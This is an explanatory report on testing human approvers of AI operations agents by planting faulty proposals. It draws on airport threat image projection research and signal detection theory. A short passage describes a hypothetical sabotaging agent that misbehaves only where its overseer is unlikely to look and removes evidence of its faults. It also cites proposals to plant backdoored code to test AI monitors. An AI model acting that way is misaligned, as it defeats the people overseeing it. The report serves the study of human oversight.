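# Planting faulty proposals to test whether human approvers of AI operations agents still catch them

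## What is a planted faulty proposal, and what can it show that an approval log cannot?

A planted faulty proposal, or *seed*, is a deliberately wrong recommendation that an organisation places among an AI system's genuine ones to find out whether the person who must approve them notices the fault. The AI system is an *operations agent*, which diagnoses faults in running software or infrastructure and proposes or carries out fixes. A *proposal* is a specific action that the agent submits to a human for approval, with its diagnosis and evidence. That human, the *approver*, can accept, reject or edit the proposal, or escalate it to someone else. The stream of proposals that reaches approvers is the *approval queue*.

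Approvers are there to catch agents' mistakes, but a good agent makes so few that an approver may go weeks with nothing to reject. During those weeks, the approval log looks the same whether the approver checks every proposal or has stopped reading them. A planted faulty proposal can distinguish the two cases because the people who planted it know it should be rejected.

### An approval at 3:47 in the morning

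Microsoft's documentation for the operations agent on Azure, its cloud platform, describes an ordinary case. At 3:47 a.m. an alert comes in for high memory use on a production application called prod-api. The agent finds that memory use is at 94% and has climbed for about two hours, that nobody has deployed new code recently, and that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It posts these findings to the incident thread and recommends a restart, with Approve and Deny buttons. The on-call engineer presses Approve. The agent restarts the application, finds memory use at 42%, and marks the incident as resolved.

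The buttons cover only some of the agent's actions. In Microsoft's Review mode, commands that change infrastructure need the engineer's approval, while commands that only read data run immediately. According to a companion page from Microsoft, the agent also sends emails and chat posts without approval.

The engineer in this story may have opened the memory graph and checked the deployment history, or may have approved the restart half asleep. The audit trail records the agent's identity, the operation, the time it ran, the diagnosis behind it and the result, all of which would be the same in either case. Even the recorded success is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it looks, since a restart frees memory more or less regardless of what filled it. If the diagnosis had been wrong, memory could still have dropped to 42% and then climbed again the next night.

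*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that when people oversee agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who approve prompt after prompt soon stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Over time, people who hand a task to automation also lose the practice that would let them notice when the automation goes wrong. The paper adds that approvals often feed back into training. If tired approvers wave proposals through and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour proposals that are easy to wave through.

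Some of the best evidence for the slow kind of damage comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy at several centres. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI-assisted detection was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could account for some of the drop. Gan and Gan's paper draws on other people's research and does not measure approvers of operations agents.

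### What the approval log leaves open

An approver who accepts 99% of proposals over a year could be carefully reviewing a very good agent, or could be reading nothing and occasionally pressing Deny. You can't distinguish these cases from the approval rate alone, because it depends on how often the agent is wrong, how often the approver notices, and how often the approver rejects a sound proposal.

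Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The contrast is some evidence of reflexive approval, but a plan gives a user far more to disagree with than a single routine command does, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

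Hospitals have the same problem with overridden warnings instead of approvals. Prescribing software warns a clinician about a drug or a dose, and the clinician usually overrides the warning. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and expert raters judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. An override may mean the warning was a duplicate or the clinician already knew of an exception. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore cautions against equating overrides with fatigue or inattention, and against relying on a single override rate.

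More detailed logs make it possible to rule out some explanations for rising approval, but not all of them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earliest and latest tenths of each person's reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The rise could still reflect trust the agents had earned, a growing backlog that pushed reviewers towards approval, or habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit because comments fell, but they concede that they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality, and that if the code had improved, approving more of it was rational. Better code would also leave reviewers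 with less to comment on, so the drop in comments is weaker evidence for habit than it seems.

Very short decision times are a reason to look closer, but they can't show whether the cases needed more attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay constant, or that fail to grow when the agent's work becomes more complex. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file. But Cigna describes the process as simple software matching of billing codes for common and relatively low-cost tests and treatments. If that is right, many of those cases may have needed little reading.

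Long response times are misleading too. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median delay before a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours even as comments became scarcer, because the delay was measured from when the code arrived and so included waiting as well as reading. An engineer who answers a 3:47 a.m. proposal at 3:51 may have spent those four minutes reading the evidence or finding a laptop.

Asking approvers about their own reviewing also has limits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they click through familiar prompts and sometimes skip review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. These admissions show that people approve without careful review, but they are a poor guide to how often a particular person does so, because that person may not know. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues,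 2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects.

Gan and Gan recommend planting errors when natural errors are too rare to supply enough test cases. With a good agent, an organisation that relied on real faults would wait a long time to collect enough of them. Each fault that approvers missed could do damage, and misses that caused no visible trouble would not be counted.

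### The catch trial and its four outcomes

A *catch trial* consists of showing one seed to one reviewer and recording the response. In the 3:47 a.m. case, a seed might include the same memory graph for prod-api and the same reasoning, but recommend restarting a different application whose memory is normal. The engineer should reject or correct it. If the engineer approves it, a technical control called an *execution block* stops it from running, so the mistake does no harm.

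The right answer to a planted proposal has to be beyond dispute. A subtler proposal might keep the restart but include evidence of a code deployment at 1:20 a.m., ten minutes before memory began to climb. The diagnosis would then look faulty, but many competent engineers would still approve the restart to gain time before undoing the deployment. Their approval would therefore reveal very little about whether they had read the evidence.

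Each decision on an item with a known answer has one of four outcomes in signal detection theory, the standard account of how people distinguish signals from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses these terms to describe the monitoring of AI systems. The table gives made-up figures for two approvers who each see 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are seeds and 990 are sound. One approver reads the evidence, while the other denies ten proposals roughly at random.

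| Outcome | Approver who reads | Approver who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fault caught (seed rejected) | 8 | 0 |
| Fault missed (seed approved) | 2 | 10 |
| Sound proposal approved | 988 | 980 |
| Sound proposal rejected | 2 | 10 |
| **Total approvals in the log** | **990** | **990** |

Both logs contain 990 approvals and 10 rejections, a rate of 99%. The *catch rate*, the share of seeds that reviewers reject or flag, is 80% for one approver and zero for the other. (Ten catch trials per person give only a rough estimate, and a real programme would need more.)

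The *false rejection rate*, the share of sound items that reviewers wrongly reject, has to be reported with the catch rate. An approver who rejected all 1,000 proposals would have a perfect catch rate and be useless, which is why Gan and Gan insist on scoring false alarms as well as misses. *EduPanel* (2026) gives both figures for experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos: they caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Together, the two figures rule out experts who object to everything or at random, which 44% alone would not do. In a live queue, the false rejection rate is harder to obtain than the catch rate. The table assumes that 990 proposals were sound, but in practice an independent expert would have to check a sample of them.

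Anthropic used a planted command to measure how often people miss a danger, which its 97% approval rate cannot show. The experiment swapped one permission prompt shown to each of 1,053 paid testers for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The testers were working in a test environment on code that was not theirs, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing manual prompts with an automated check, so the refusal rate does not apply directly to an engineer guarding a production system.

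### Where the idea comes from

The term "catch trial" comes from experiments on perception. A participant presses a button when they hear a faint tone, but on some trials the experimenter plays no tone. Someone who presses anyway is responding from habit or guesswork. In an approval queue, the habitual response is to approve, so the catch trial has to be a proposal that the approver should reject.

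The problem arose in practice with radar operators and factory inspectors, who can watch for hours with almost nothing to find. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with the real ones to improve such workers' performance. Computers later made this easier. Airports adopted *threat image projection* (TIP), software that inserts prerecorded X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the bag images a screener inspects, and companies began sending their own staff simulated phishing emails. Gan and Gan cite two other precedents: the simulated abnormal events used in requalifying nuclear reactor operators, and the faults that software engineers plant in programs to see whether their tests find them.

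Mitchell and colleagues propose the same technique for AI agents, calling the planted proposals "canaries". They regard missed canaries as direct evidence of degraded judgement, and falling review times and falling disagreement as only suggestive. They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to score well on the measure at the expense of the work.

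### Measuring attention, raising it and training skill

Broadbent's remark was about making inspectors better, while the silent trial in a hearing experiment tests how a person responds. People who propose planting faults often fail to distinguish these aims from each other or from a third, teaching reviewers to recognise faults they would otherwise miss, though each aim needs its own evidence.

Planted faults *measure* attention accurately only if approvers catch them about as often as they catch real ones. The two rates may differ if the planted faults are easier to spot or carry some telltale mark. Gan and Gan add that planted errors measure detection only of the kinds of error planted, so an approver who spots every restart aimed at the wrong target may still miss a bad change to a security setting.

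Showing that seeds *raise* attention requires evidence that reviewers with seeds in their queue catch more real faults than similar reviewers without them. A high catch rate doesn't show this, because the same approver might have been just as attentive without seeds. The aims of raising attention and measuring it can also conflict, because approvers who expect a test may read more closely. An organisation that wants alertness will welcome this, but the catch rate then no longer describes how they would behave in an untested queue.

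*Training* skill requires feedback, usually a *reveal*, the message telling a reviewer that an item was a seed and whether they caught it. Later performance on new faults shows whether the training worked. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice beat traditional clinical training for specific skills. This is encouraging, but a scheduled simulator session is very different from an unannounced fake proposal at 3:47 a.m. A tired expert and an alert novice who cannot read a memory graph will both approve the bad restart, but the expert needs a break and the novice needs teaching. Mitchell and colleagues would let a missed canary trigger a break, a rotation or retraining, but the miss alone does not show which the reviewer needs.

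### Honest mistakes and sabotage

The seeds discussed here imitate honest mistakes by an agent that is trying to fix the fault. Some proposed tests have a different target. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests planting flaws, such as a backdoored code change, across all of a company's AI agent activity and counting those that neither the AI monitors nor the staff identify. A backdoor is a way into a system that whoever put it there wants to keep hidden.

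When AI agents make honest mistakes, the record tends to contain evidence of them. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of AI agent systems and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Most of the tasks were research questions rather than server faults, and an AI model did the annotation, so the exact percentages may not apply to operations work. If the pattern does hold there, an approver who reads the evidence will often have a contradiction to find, and a realistic planted proposal should contain one too, such as a graph for one application attached to a proposal to restart another.

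A sabotaging agent would have reason to remove that contradiction. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility of an agent that predicts what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and misbehaves only there. An approver could catch every planted proposal that imitates an honest mistake and still approve that agent's proposals, so these catch rates don't estimate protection against such an agent.

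## How does threat image projection work, and does it predict the detection of real threats?

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection (TIP) and with *covert tests*, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint unannounced. The same screeners take both tests, so researchers can check whether those who catch more projected weapons also catch more real ones. The usefulness of a seed catch rate in an approval queue likewise depends on whether approvers who catch more seeds also catch more real faulty proposals.

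### One projection, step by step

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine at one international airport in Europe. *Screeners*, the security officers at the checkpoint, take turns at the X-ray machine, usually for about 20 minutes at a time. Each logs in with a personal ID so the system can attribute every response to one person.

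Most of the bag images a screener sees are unaltered. For a small share of bags, the software picks a random image from its library, such as a knife seen from one side, and merges it into the picture of the passenger's bag at a random position. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the projection removed, because the bag could also contain a real threat. If there was no projection, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

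Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that if a screener doesn't respond to a projection within a set time, a message reports the miss. Each projection is therefore a complete catch trial with immediate feedback, and the system adds the result to the screener's personal record.

Airports typically project threats into 1% to 4% of bags. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied aimed for 2.9%. It used two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 images. About 600 of these showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. Each object appeared from four angles, so each library held about 250 different objects. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them, but not which bags it would use.

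Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum TIP catch rate must take remedial training and pass an X-ray image test before they resume screening. They say these requirements are based on the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which sets out detailed aviation security rules for the EU. Buser and colleagues add that some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

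The United States has a similar rule, described in *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. TSA is responsible for screening at nearly 440 American airports. Its policy requires the agency's director at each airport to check TIP results every month and to send anyone below a target percentage to remedial training. TSA keeps the target secret.

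Pulling a screener off the job under these rules is justified only if TIP scores consistently separate good screeners from poor ones and track their performance with real objects.

### Projecting an item or showing a whole bag

The procedure above adds a fake item to the image of a real bag. The alternative is to show a prerecorded image of an entire bag that isn't there. Hofer and Schwaninger compared the two methods, using projected items for screeners of cabin baggage and whole prerecorded bags for screeners of hold (checked) baggage.

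Whole bags have clear advantages for measurement. Experts can look at each picture beforehand and discard any that seem odd or far too easy. The threat always sits in the same place in the same bag, so the picture is equally difficult for every screener. With projection, the same gun may land in a nearly empty tray for one screener and behind a laptop and cables for another.

Planting pictures of whole bags also lets an airport measure false rejections, because some of the pictures can show bags that experts know to be harmless. In Hofer and Schwaninger's hold baggage study, 64 bombs each appeared in eight bags of varying difficulty, and each bag also appeared without its bomb, so half of the planted pictures were harmless.

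Cabin systems don't produce such a clean count of false rejections, because they record an alarm whenever a screener presses the button and no projection is present, even if the screener has found something real. Buser and colleagues note that many rejections at their airport were of bags that broke a rule, such as by holding a bottle of more than 100 ml. Among the 333 cabin screeners in Hofer and Schwaninger's study, these alarms ranged from 0% of bags for one person to 19% for another. Without a false rejection rate, the catch rate of someone who stops almost a fifth of all bags is hard to interpret.

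Cabin checkpoints don't use images of whole bags because screeners there can see the passengers and their luggage. If the screen showed a suitcase while a rucksack came out of the machine, the screener would know it was a test. Many hold baggage screeners work apart from the passengers and have nothing to compare the image with.

An engineer approving an AI agent's proposals is in some ways closer to the cabin screener, because the engineer can open the live memory graph for prod-api and see that a fictional incident is not happening. A wholly fictional incident is easier to control and score, but a diligent approver could recognize it as a test by doing the checks that the test is meant to encourage. Those checks are less likely to reveal the test if the fault is inserted into a genuine incident, but faults inserted this way vary in difficulty.

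### Do the scores separate better screeners from worse ones?

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from chance. Buser and colleagues cite textbook advice that 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but that a score with consequences for an individual should reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

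To estimate how reliable the scores are, researchers split each screener's results into two halves and check whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. Hofer and Schwaninger did this for their cabin screeners by comparing odd and even days over seven months, with a projection in one bag in 50. The correlation was 0.19 for a single month's data and only 0.33 for all seven months. Splitting the data leaves fewer trials behind each score, which weakens the correlation, but the standard correction for this would only raise 0.33 to about 0.50. When they compared successive months, the highest correlation was 0.58. With correlations this low, an airport could not fairly use the scores to decide who needed retraining.

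The hold baggage results were much more consistent. Among 74 screeners, scores from odd and even days correlated at 0.70 for one month of data and 0.94 for sixteen months. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest that the constant difficulty of the prepared bags helped. The cabin test was also too easy. Cabin screeners had practised on the same library for several weeks before the study began, and nearly all of them scored close to the maximum. The hold screeners had practised on different images from those used in the test, and their scores were lower and more spread out.

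Twenty years later, Buser and colleagues studied cabin baggage again with a much larger dataset of 1,199,838 TIP events, collected from 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. Their method was also better because they worked out how reliability grows with the number of events, whereas Hofer and Schwaninger had grouped results by month without tracking how many projections each person saw. The table shows how many events each screener needed in three of the eight half-year periods and, in brackets, the share of screeners who saw fewer.

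| Half-year period | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 events (16%) | 159 events (25%) | 357 events (52%) |
| Fifth | 112 events (16%) | 191 events (21%) | 429 events (50%) |
| Eighth | 189 events (53%) | 324 events (82%) | 728 events (100%) |

So cabin TIP can be reliable, and projecting items into real bags is no fatal flaw, but it takes a lot of trials. A screener saw 345 projections per half-year on average, which at a rate of 2.9% means inspecting roughly 12,000 bags. Even that was too few for the highest standard in any of the eight periods. In the last period the airport had enough data to meet the 0.8 standard for fewer than one screener in five. (By then, according to the airport, more screeners were working part-time in other areas or on machines outside the study, so they saw fewer projections.)

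The number of events needed doubled over the four years because the scores went up. The average catch rate was below 90% in the first five periods and then climbed further, which left less room for screeners to differ. If one screener catches 95 projections out of 100 and another catches 97, the gap may reflect a small difference in skill or just bad luck, such as a gun placed behind a laptop. Measurement error fell during the study, so individual scores became more precise, but the real differences between screeners shrank faster. If all screeners were equally excellent, reliability would be zero, but that would not be a problem.

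The scores may have risen because screeners had learned the images in the library, and Buser and colleagues could not separate this from a real improvement in skill. The two libraries held about 250 objects each, so a screener who saw the average number of projections for all four years would have seen each object about five times, or somewhat less often allowing for replacements. Some recognition seems likely. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more images when the average score approaches 90%, starting with the ones that nearly everybody catches.

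TSA does something similar in the United States. According to GAO, it uses TIP results to find images that are easy enough to replace with harder ones, and images that screeners miss so often that they may be unrealistically hard.

### Do the scores predict the detection of real objects?

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting projected images. Covert tests are the closest available check on this, because they use a real object in a real bag, even though the person carrying it means no harm.

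Early results were mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) tested whether a modified mobile game could predict screeners' job performance, and also examined TIP scores and covert-test results. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, TIP scores correlated with covert-test results at 0.31 in one dataset and not at all in a second. A correlation of 0.31 means that one score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Mitroff and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether TIP is a valid way to assess screeners.

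Buser and colleagues had data from about 1,190 covert tests of some 470 screeners. The airport recruited auditors and sent them through security with guns, knives, imitation bombs or other prohibited items. The analysis used only the tests in which the item was in cabin baggage, where the screener at the X-ray machine could see it. For each test, the researchers averaged the screener's TIP catch rate over the six months before and after, then estimated how well that average predicted the test result, controlling for the type of item, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty of the test.

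Screeners with better TIP scores did better on the covert tests. For each additional standard deviation in TIP score, the odds of finding the real item were about 1.46 times as high. Screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests overall. Given that average, the odds ratio implies a catch rate of about 85% for a screener one standard deviation above the mean TIP score, and about 72% for a screener one standard deviation below.

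That difference is useful and, with this many tests, very unlikely to be chance, but it is modest compared with the effect of the test's complexity. In the same model, the odds of finding an item in the most complex group of tests were only about 12% of the odds in the simplest group. Hindsight may explain some of that gap, since the airport's staff reviewed each test's difficulty after the outcome was known. Still, a screener with an excellent TIP score is probably less likely to find a well-hidden bomb than a screener with a mediocre score is to find an obvious gun.

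"Predict" is also used loosely here, because the TIP average included projections from the months after each covert test. Staff discussed every result with the screeners involved, so a failed covert test could have changed the TIP scores used to predict it. If screeners who failed became more careful afterwards, the relationship would have looked weaker than it was. Using only projections from before each test would avoid this problem.

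Screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items hidden in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who catches 90% of projected threats would catch 90% of actual ones. They take the gap as a sign that TIP isn't perfectly realistic and that some projections are too easy. The gap could also reflect how hard the airport made its covert tests, since quality control staff decided what to hide and where. Neither the projections nor the covert tests are a random sample of what real attackers do.

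The airport results support a limited use of seeds in approval queues. A seed catch rate could plausibly show that one team reviews more carefully than another, or that a team has become less careful over time. The results give no reason to think that an approver who catches 90% of seeds also catches 90% of the agent's genuine mistakes.

It is unclear how far the airport results can be relied on, because they come from one airport, the data are confidential, and the machines did not detect explosives automatically. Schwaninger is also an author of nearly all the TIP studies discussed here, including the one from 2005 and the two on artificial-looking images below. The studies are careful, and the 2005 results were unfavorable to TIP, but the only result from a different group, that of Mitroff and colleagues, is mixed.

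### Projections that look fake

An *artefact* is a feature that shows a planted item is a test and that a real threat would lack. Because some screeners had told an ethnographer that they recognised TIP images by their artificial look, Riz à Porta and colleagues measured how common such artefacts were.

For their 2022 study, they interviewed nine screeners, then asked 51 others to rate 600 TIP images from an airport's machines. Two kinds of artefact stood out. In *placement artefacts*, which affected 17% of images, the projected item seems to pass through something solid, such as a bomb embedded in the heel of a shoe. In *alignment artefacts*, which affected 15%, the item lies at an implausible angle to the other contents, such as a bomb tilted at 45 degrees among neatly packed clothes. At least one of the two appeared in 24% of images.

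An image can also show an unrealistic scenario without having any technical flaws. Screeners described guns lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put them. Raters judged that 26% of images showed an unrealistic scenario, and that 34% had an artefact or an unrealistic scenario. Trays of loose items such as shoes, jackets and wallets were the main source, with at least one of these problems in 65% of projections, compared with 8% of projections into actual bags.

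These figures probably overstate what a screener notices at work. The raters had just received an hour's introduction to artefacts, knew that every image contained a projection, and could press a button to put a red frame around it. Even so, only 14% of images seemed artificial to them overall, before they rated particular flaws. None of the nine interviewees had noticed any clue outside the picture, such as a short delay while the software ran.

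Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then tested whether artefacts helped screeners detect threats. In a simulated screening task, 83 screeners viewed the same 600 images mixed with images of harmless bags, so that a quarter of all the images contained a threat. Screeners caught items with alignment artefacts more often, but placement artefacts made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that an object at an odd angle attracts attention before the screener recognises it, whereas a screener notices a placement artefact, such as a bomb sticking through a shoe, only after finding the threat.

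The overall effect was small. Removing alignment artefacts would have raised the miss rate for the affected images by about 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six was affected, so the airport's overall miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. The researchers compared existing images rather than adding or removing artefacts themselves, so this estimate assumes that their statistical model correctly represents cause and effect. It also comes from a task in which threats were far more common than at a checkpoint.

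Easy bags distorted the scores much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out projections into bags with few contents, the catch rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Smugglers are likely to prefer cluttered bags, so the lower rate may be more relevant. To deal with both problems, they propose projecting more often into bags of at least medium complexity, where only 6% of images had artefacts.

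The airport evidence suggests spending at least as much effort on the difficulty of planted proposals as on removing telltale marks, such as an odd timestamp or a phrase the agent never uses. A proposal to restart an application that obviously has nothing to do with the alert could look perfectly authentic and still be far easier to catch than the mistakes a good agent makes.

### Why airports still need covert tests

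Buser and colleagues found that TIP predicts covert-test results, but they advise airports to keep using both. TIP tests only how well a person reads an X-ray image. A covert test can also reveal whether staff properly search a bag that the screener has correctly flagged, or whether they find an item hidden under someone's clothes.

Another reason is that the feedback may mislead screeners. If every weapon a screener sees turns out to be a projection, the screener may start to read the message "no projection" as "no threat", when it actually means that whatever looked suspicious is really in the bag. Occasional real objects teach screeners to read the message correctly. Similarly, if seeds were the only faulty proposals approvers ever saw, they might assume that rejecting a proposal that wasn't a seed was a false alarm.

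Covert tests can also prompt an organisation to act when routine scores do not. In 2015 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees TSA, covertly tested TSA checkpoints. According to DHS's Office of Inspector General (2015), the head of the department summoned TSA's leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results and ordered a plan to correct the failures. GAO reports that TSA then ran an eight-hour course for its whole screening workforce, and about 98% had completed it by the end of that fiscal year.

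But covert tests are reliable only if they stay secret. TSA was running about 6,500 tests a year in a programme that used local people to carry the items. Some airports had suspiciously high catch rates, so in 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat the same kind of test at 40 airports. Screeners did worse against the contractor's testers, and the results differed from the earlier ones at most of the airports. TSA officials concluded that the earlier results had probably overstated screeners' performance.

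The two sets of results probably differed because screeners knew some of the testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find people the screeners would not recognise. They had turned to new recruits, members of the National Guard, local government employees and FBI staff. The difference later narrowed, which TSA attributed to better communication with the airports.

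This matters for the 79% that Buser and colleagues report, because the airport also organised those tests itself. Nothing in their paper suggests that screeners recognised the auditors. If some did, the true catch rate for real items would be lower than 79%, and the gap between the catch rates for projected and real threats would be wider.

GAO reviewed TSA's covert testing again in 2019 and observed 26 of the tests. The trade outlet HSToday reported that the auditors found TSA had become better at running the tests, but that its new process for fixing the vulnerabilities the tests revealed had not fully worked.

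### What US auditors found in the TIP data

TIP had more mundane problems in the United States. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2014, some airports sent TSA no TIP results for a whole year. The worst year was 2013, when nearly 14% of airports sent none. This was partly because TSA had installed new X-ray machines whose software was incompatible with TIP, so screeners using them went untested for an extended period. Elsewhere, older machines ran the tests but could not upload the results, and staff did not upload them by hand. TSA had no process for checking which airports had reported.

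Because of these gaps, TSA was choosing which images to replace from incomplete results, and it could not be sure that low scorers everywhere were getting the remedial training its policy required. GAO published no scores because it considered the data too unreliable and too sensitive. It also found that TSA had never analysed the results nationally to see which threats screeners were missing or what training they needed.

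TSA agreed to fix both problems. By early 2017 it was sending its regional offices monthly lists of airports with missing data. According to GAO, TSA reported in July 2017 that it had analyzed several months of national results and decided they were of little use for designing training, because the projections were random. It said it would instead rely on intelligence about current threats, covert tests and dedicated image-reading sessions.

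Random projections can still show that a particular screener is struggling, and TSA kept them for that purpose and to keep staff alert. But an organisation that wants to know which kinds of fault its reviewers miss has to deliberately plant enough of each kind and record which is which. TSA also called TIP an effective tool for vigilance, but GAO's account of the decision mentions no comparison with screeners who worked without projections.

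## Do planted faults make reviewers more alert, or only measure them?

The TSA kept threat image projection partly because it believed that it keeps screeners alert. Laboratory experiments are fairly good evidence that planted targets can raise attention, but there is much less evidence from workplaces.

If seeds do raise attention, they also complicate the measurement. A catch rate measured with seeds includes the effect of any *reactivity* they cause, which is the change in behaviour that comes from being tested or expecting a test.

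### Why a seed might change its reviewer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw American airport security before the TSA, argued that planted threats can make screeners more alert. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) reasoned that bomb screeners almost never see a bomb, so they get no fresh information about what bombs look like and start to forget the steps of a careful inspection. Nearly all their alarms are false, and false alarms tend to have unpleasant consequences, so over time screeners become reluctant to raise alarms.

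Approvers of an AI agent's proposals have similar incentives. If an engineer delays a sound restart, the outage lasts longer and colleagues will notice, but they won't notice if the engineer approves it without reading the evidence.

Seeds could counteract this in three ways. They make faults more frequent, they supply feedback that is otherwise missing, and they give reviewers a reason to expect a check. How an organisation should use seeds depends on which of these makes reviewers more alert. If it is frequency, the organisation needs many seeds. If it is feedback, revealing the seeds to reviewers afterwards matters most. If expecting a check is enough, announcing the seeding and planting a few faults might achieve most of the benefit.

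### People miss what they rarely see

By the end of the 1950s, psychologists studying monitoring tasks had found that people detect a larger percentage of signals when signals come more often. This gave them a reason to try adding artificial signals to monitoring sessions. But the finding doesn't show that artificial signals help people detect real ones, because a higher overall percentage could come entirely from the artificial signals.

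Those experiments are also an imperfect guide to approval queues. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older studies used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An agent's proposal stays on the screen too, so the more recent research on searching images is the closer comparison.

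In that research, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people are much more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting prevalence, the share of items that contain a target, from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. The effect appears in trained radiologists and airport security officers as well as in students.

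People searching for rare targets give up sooner, look at fewer objects before they do, and raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The drop in false alarms suggests that people don't simply get worse at the task when targets are rare, since carelessness about telling bombs from hairdryers would give them no reason to raise fewer false alarms.

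In signal detection theory, a reviewer can change in *sensitivity*, which is how well they tell targets from everything else, or in *criterion*, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that rarity mainly shifts the criterion. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms.

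The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attempts that failed: showing people in real time which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, splitting each image into two halves, and making people wait before they could answer. Filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Having two people search every image helped in one study but not in another.

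One method eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But this produces a suspect in every image, and most images contain no target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the suspect was a target, the effect came back.

### Short bursts of frequent targets

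A remedy that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007 worked better. People searched pictures of baggage for guns and knives, which were rare, and received no feedback on their answers. In the middle of this work, the researchers inserted a short burst of trials in which half of the bags contained a weapon. After each answer in the burst, a red circle marked any weapon, and text praised the searcher for finding it or reported the miss. People who had been through the burst missed fewer of the rare weapons in the ordinary trials. The burst used different examples of weapons from the ordinary trials, so people were not just recognising pictures they had already seen.

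Caruso and colleagues describe the result as a more liberal criterion that persisted when targets became rare again. In their explanation, searchers who got feedback only during the burst used it to estimate how common weapons were in general, so they expected more weapons in the ordinary bags than there were and needed less evidence to report one. On this account, the burst made searchers more willing to report a weapon but no better at telling one from a hairdryer.

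That would still be useful, but the approver would also reject more sound proposals. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are faulty, and an approver catches half of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. If the approver becomes more willing to reject proposals but no better at telling good from bad, then on the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, raising the catch rate from 50% to 70% would raise the false rejection rate to about 6%. The approver would catch two more faults and wrongly reject about 43 more sound proposals. That is worthwhile if the faults could delete a customer database, but probably not if they would only cause needless restarts.

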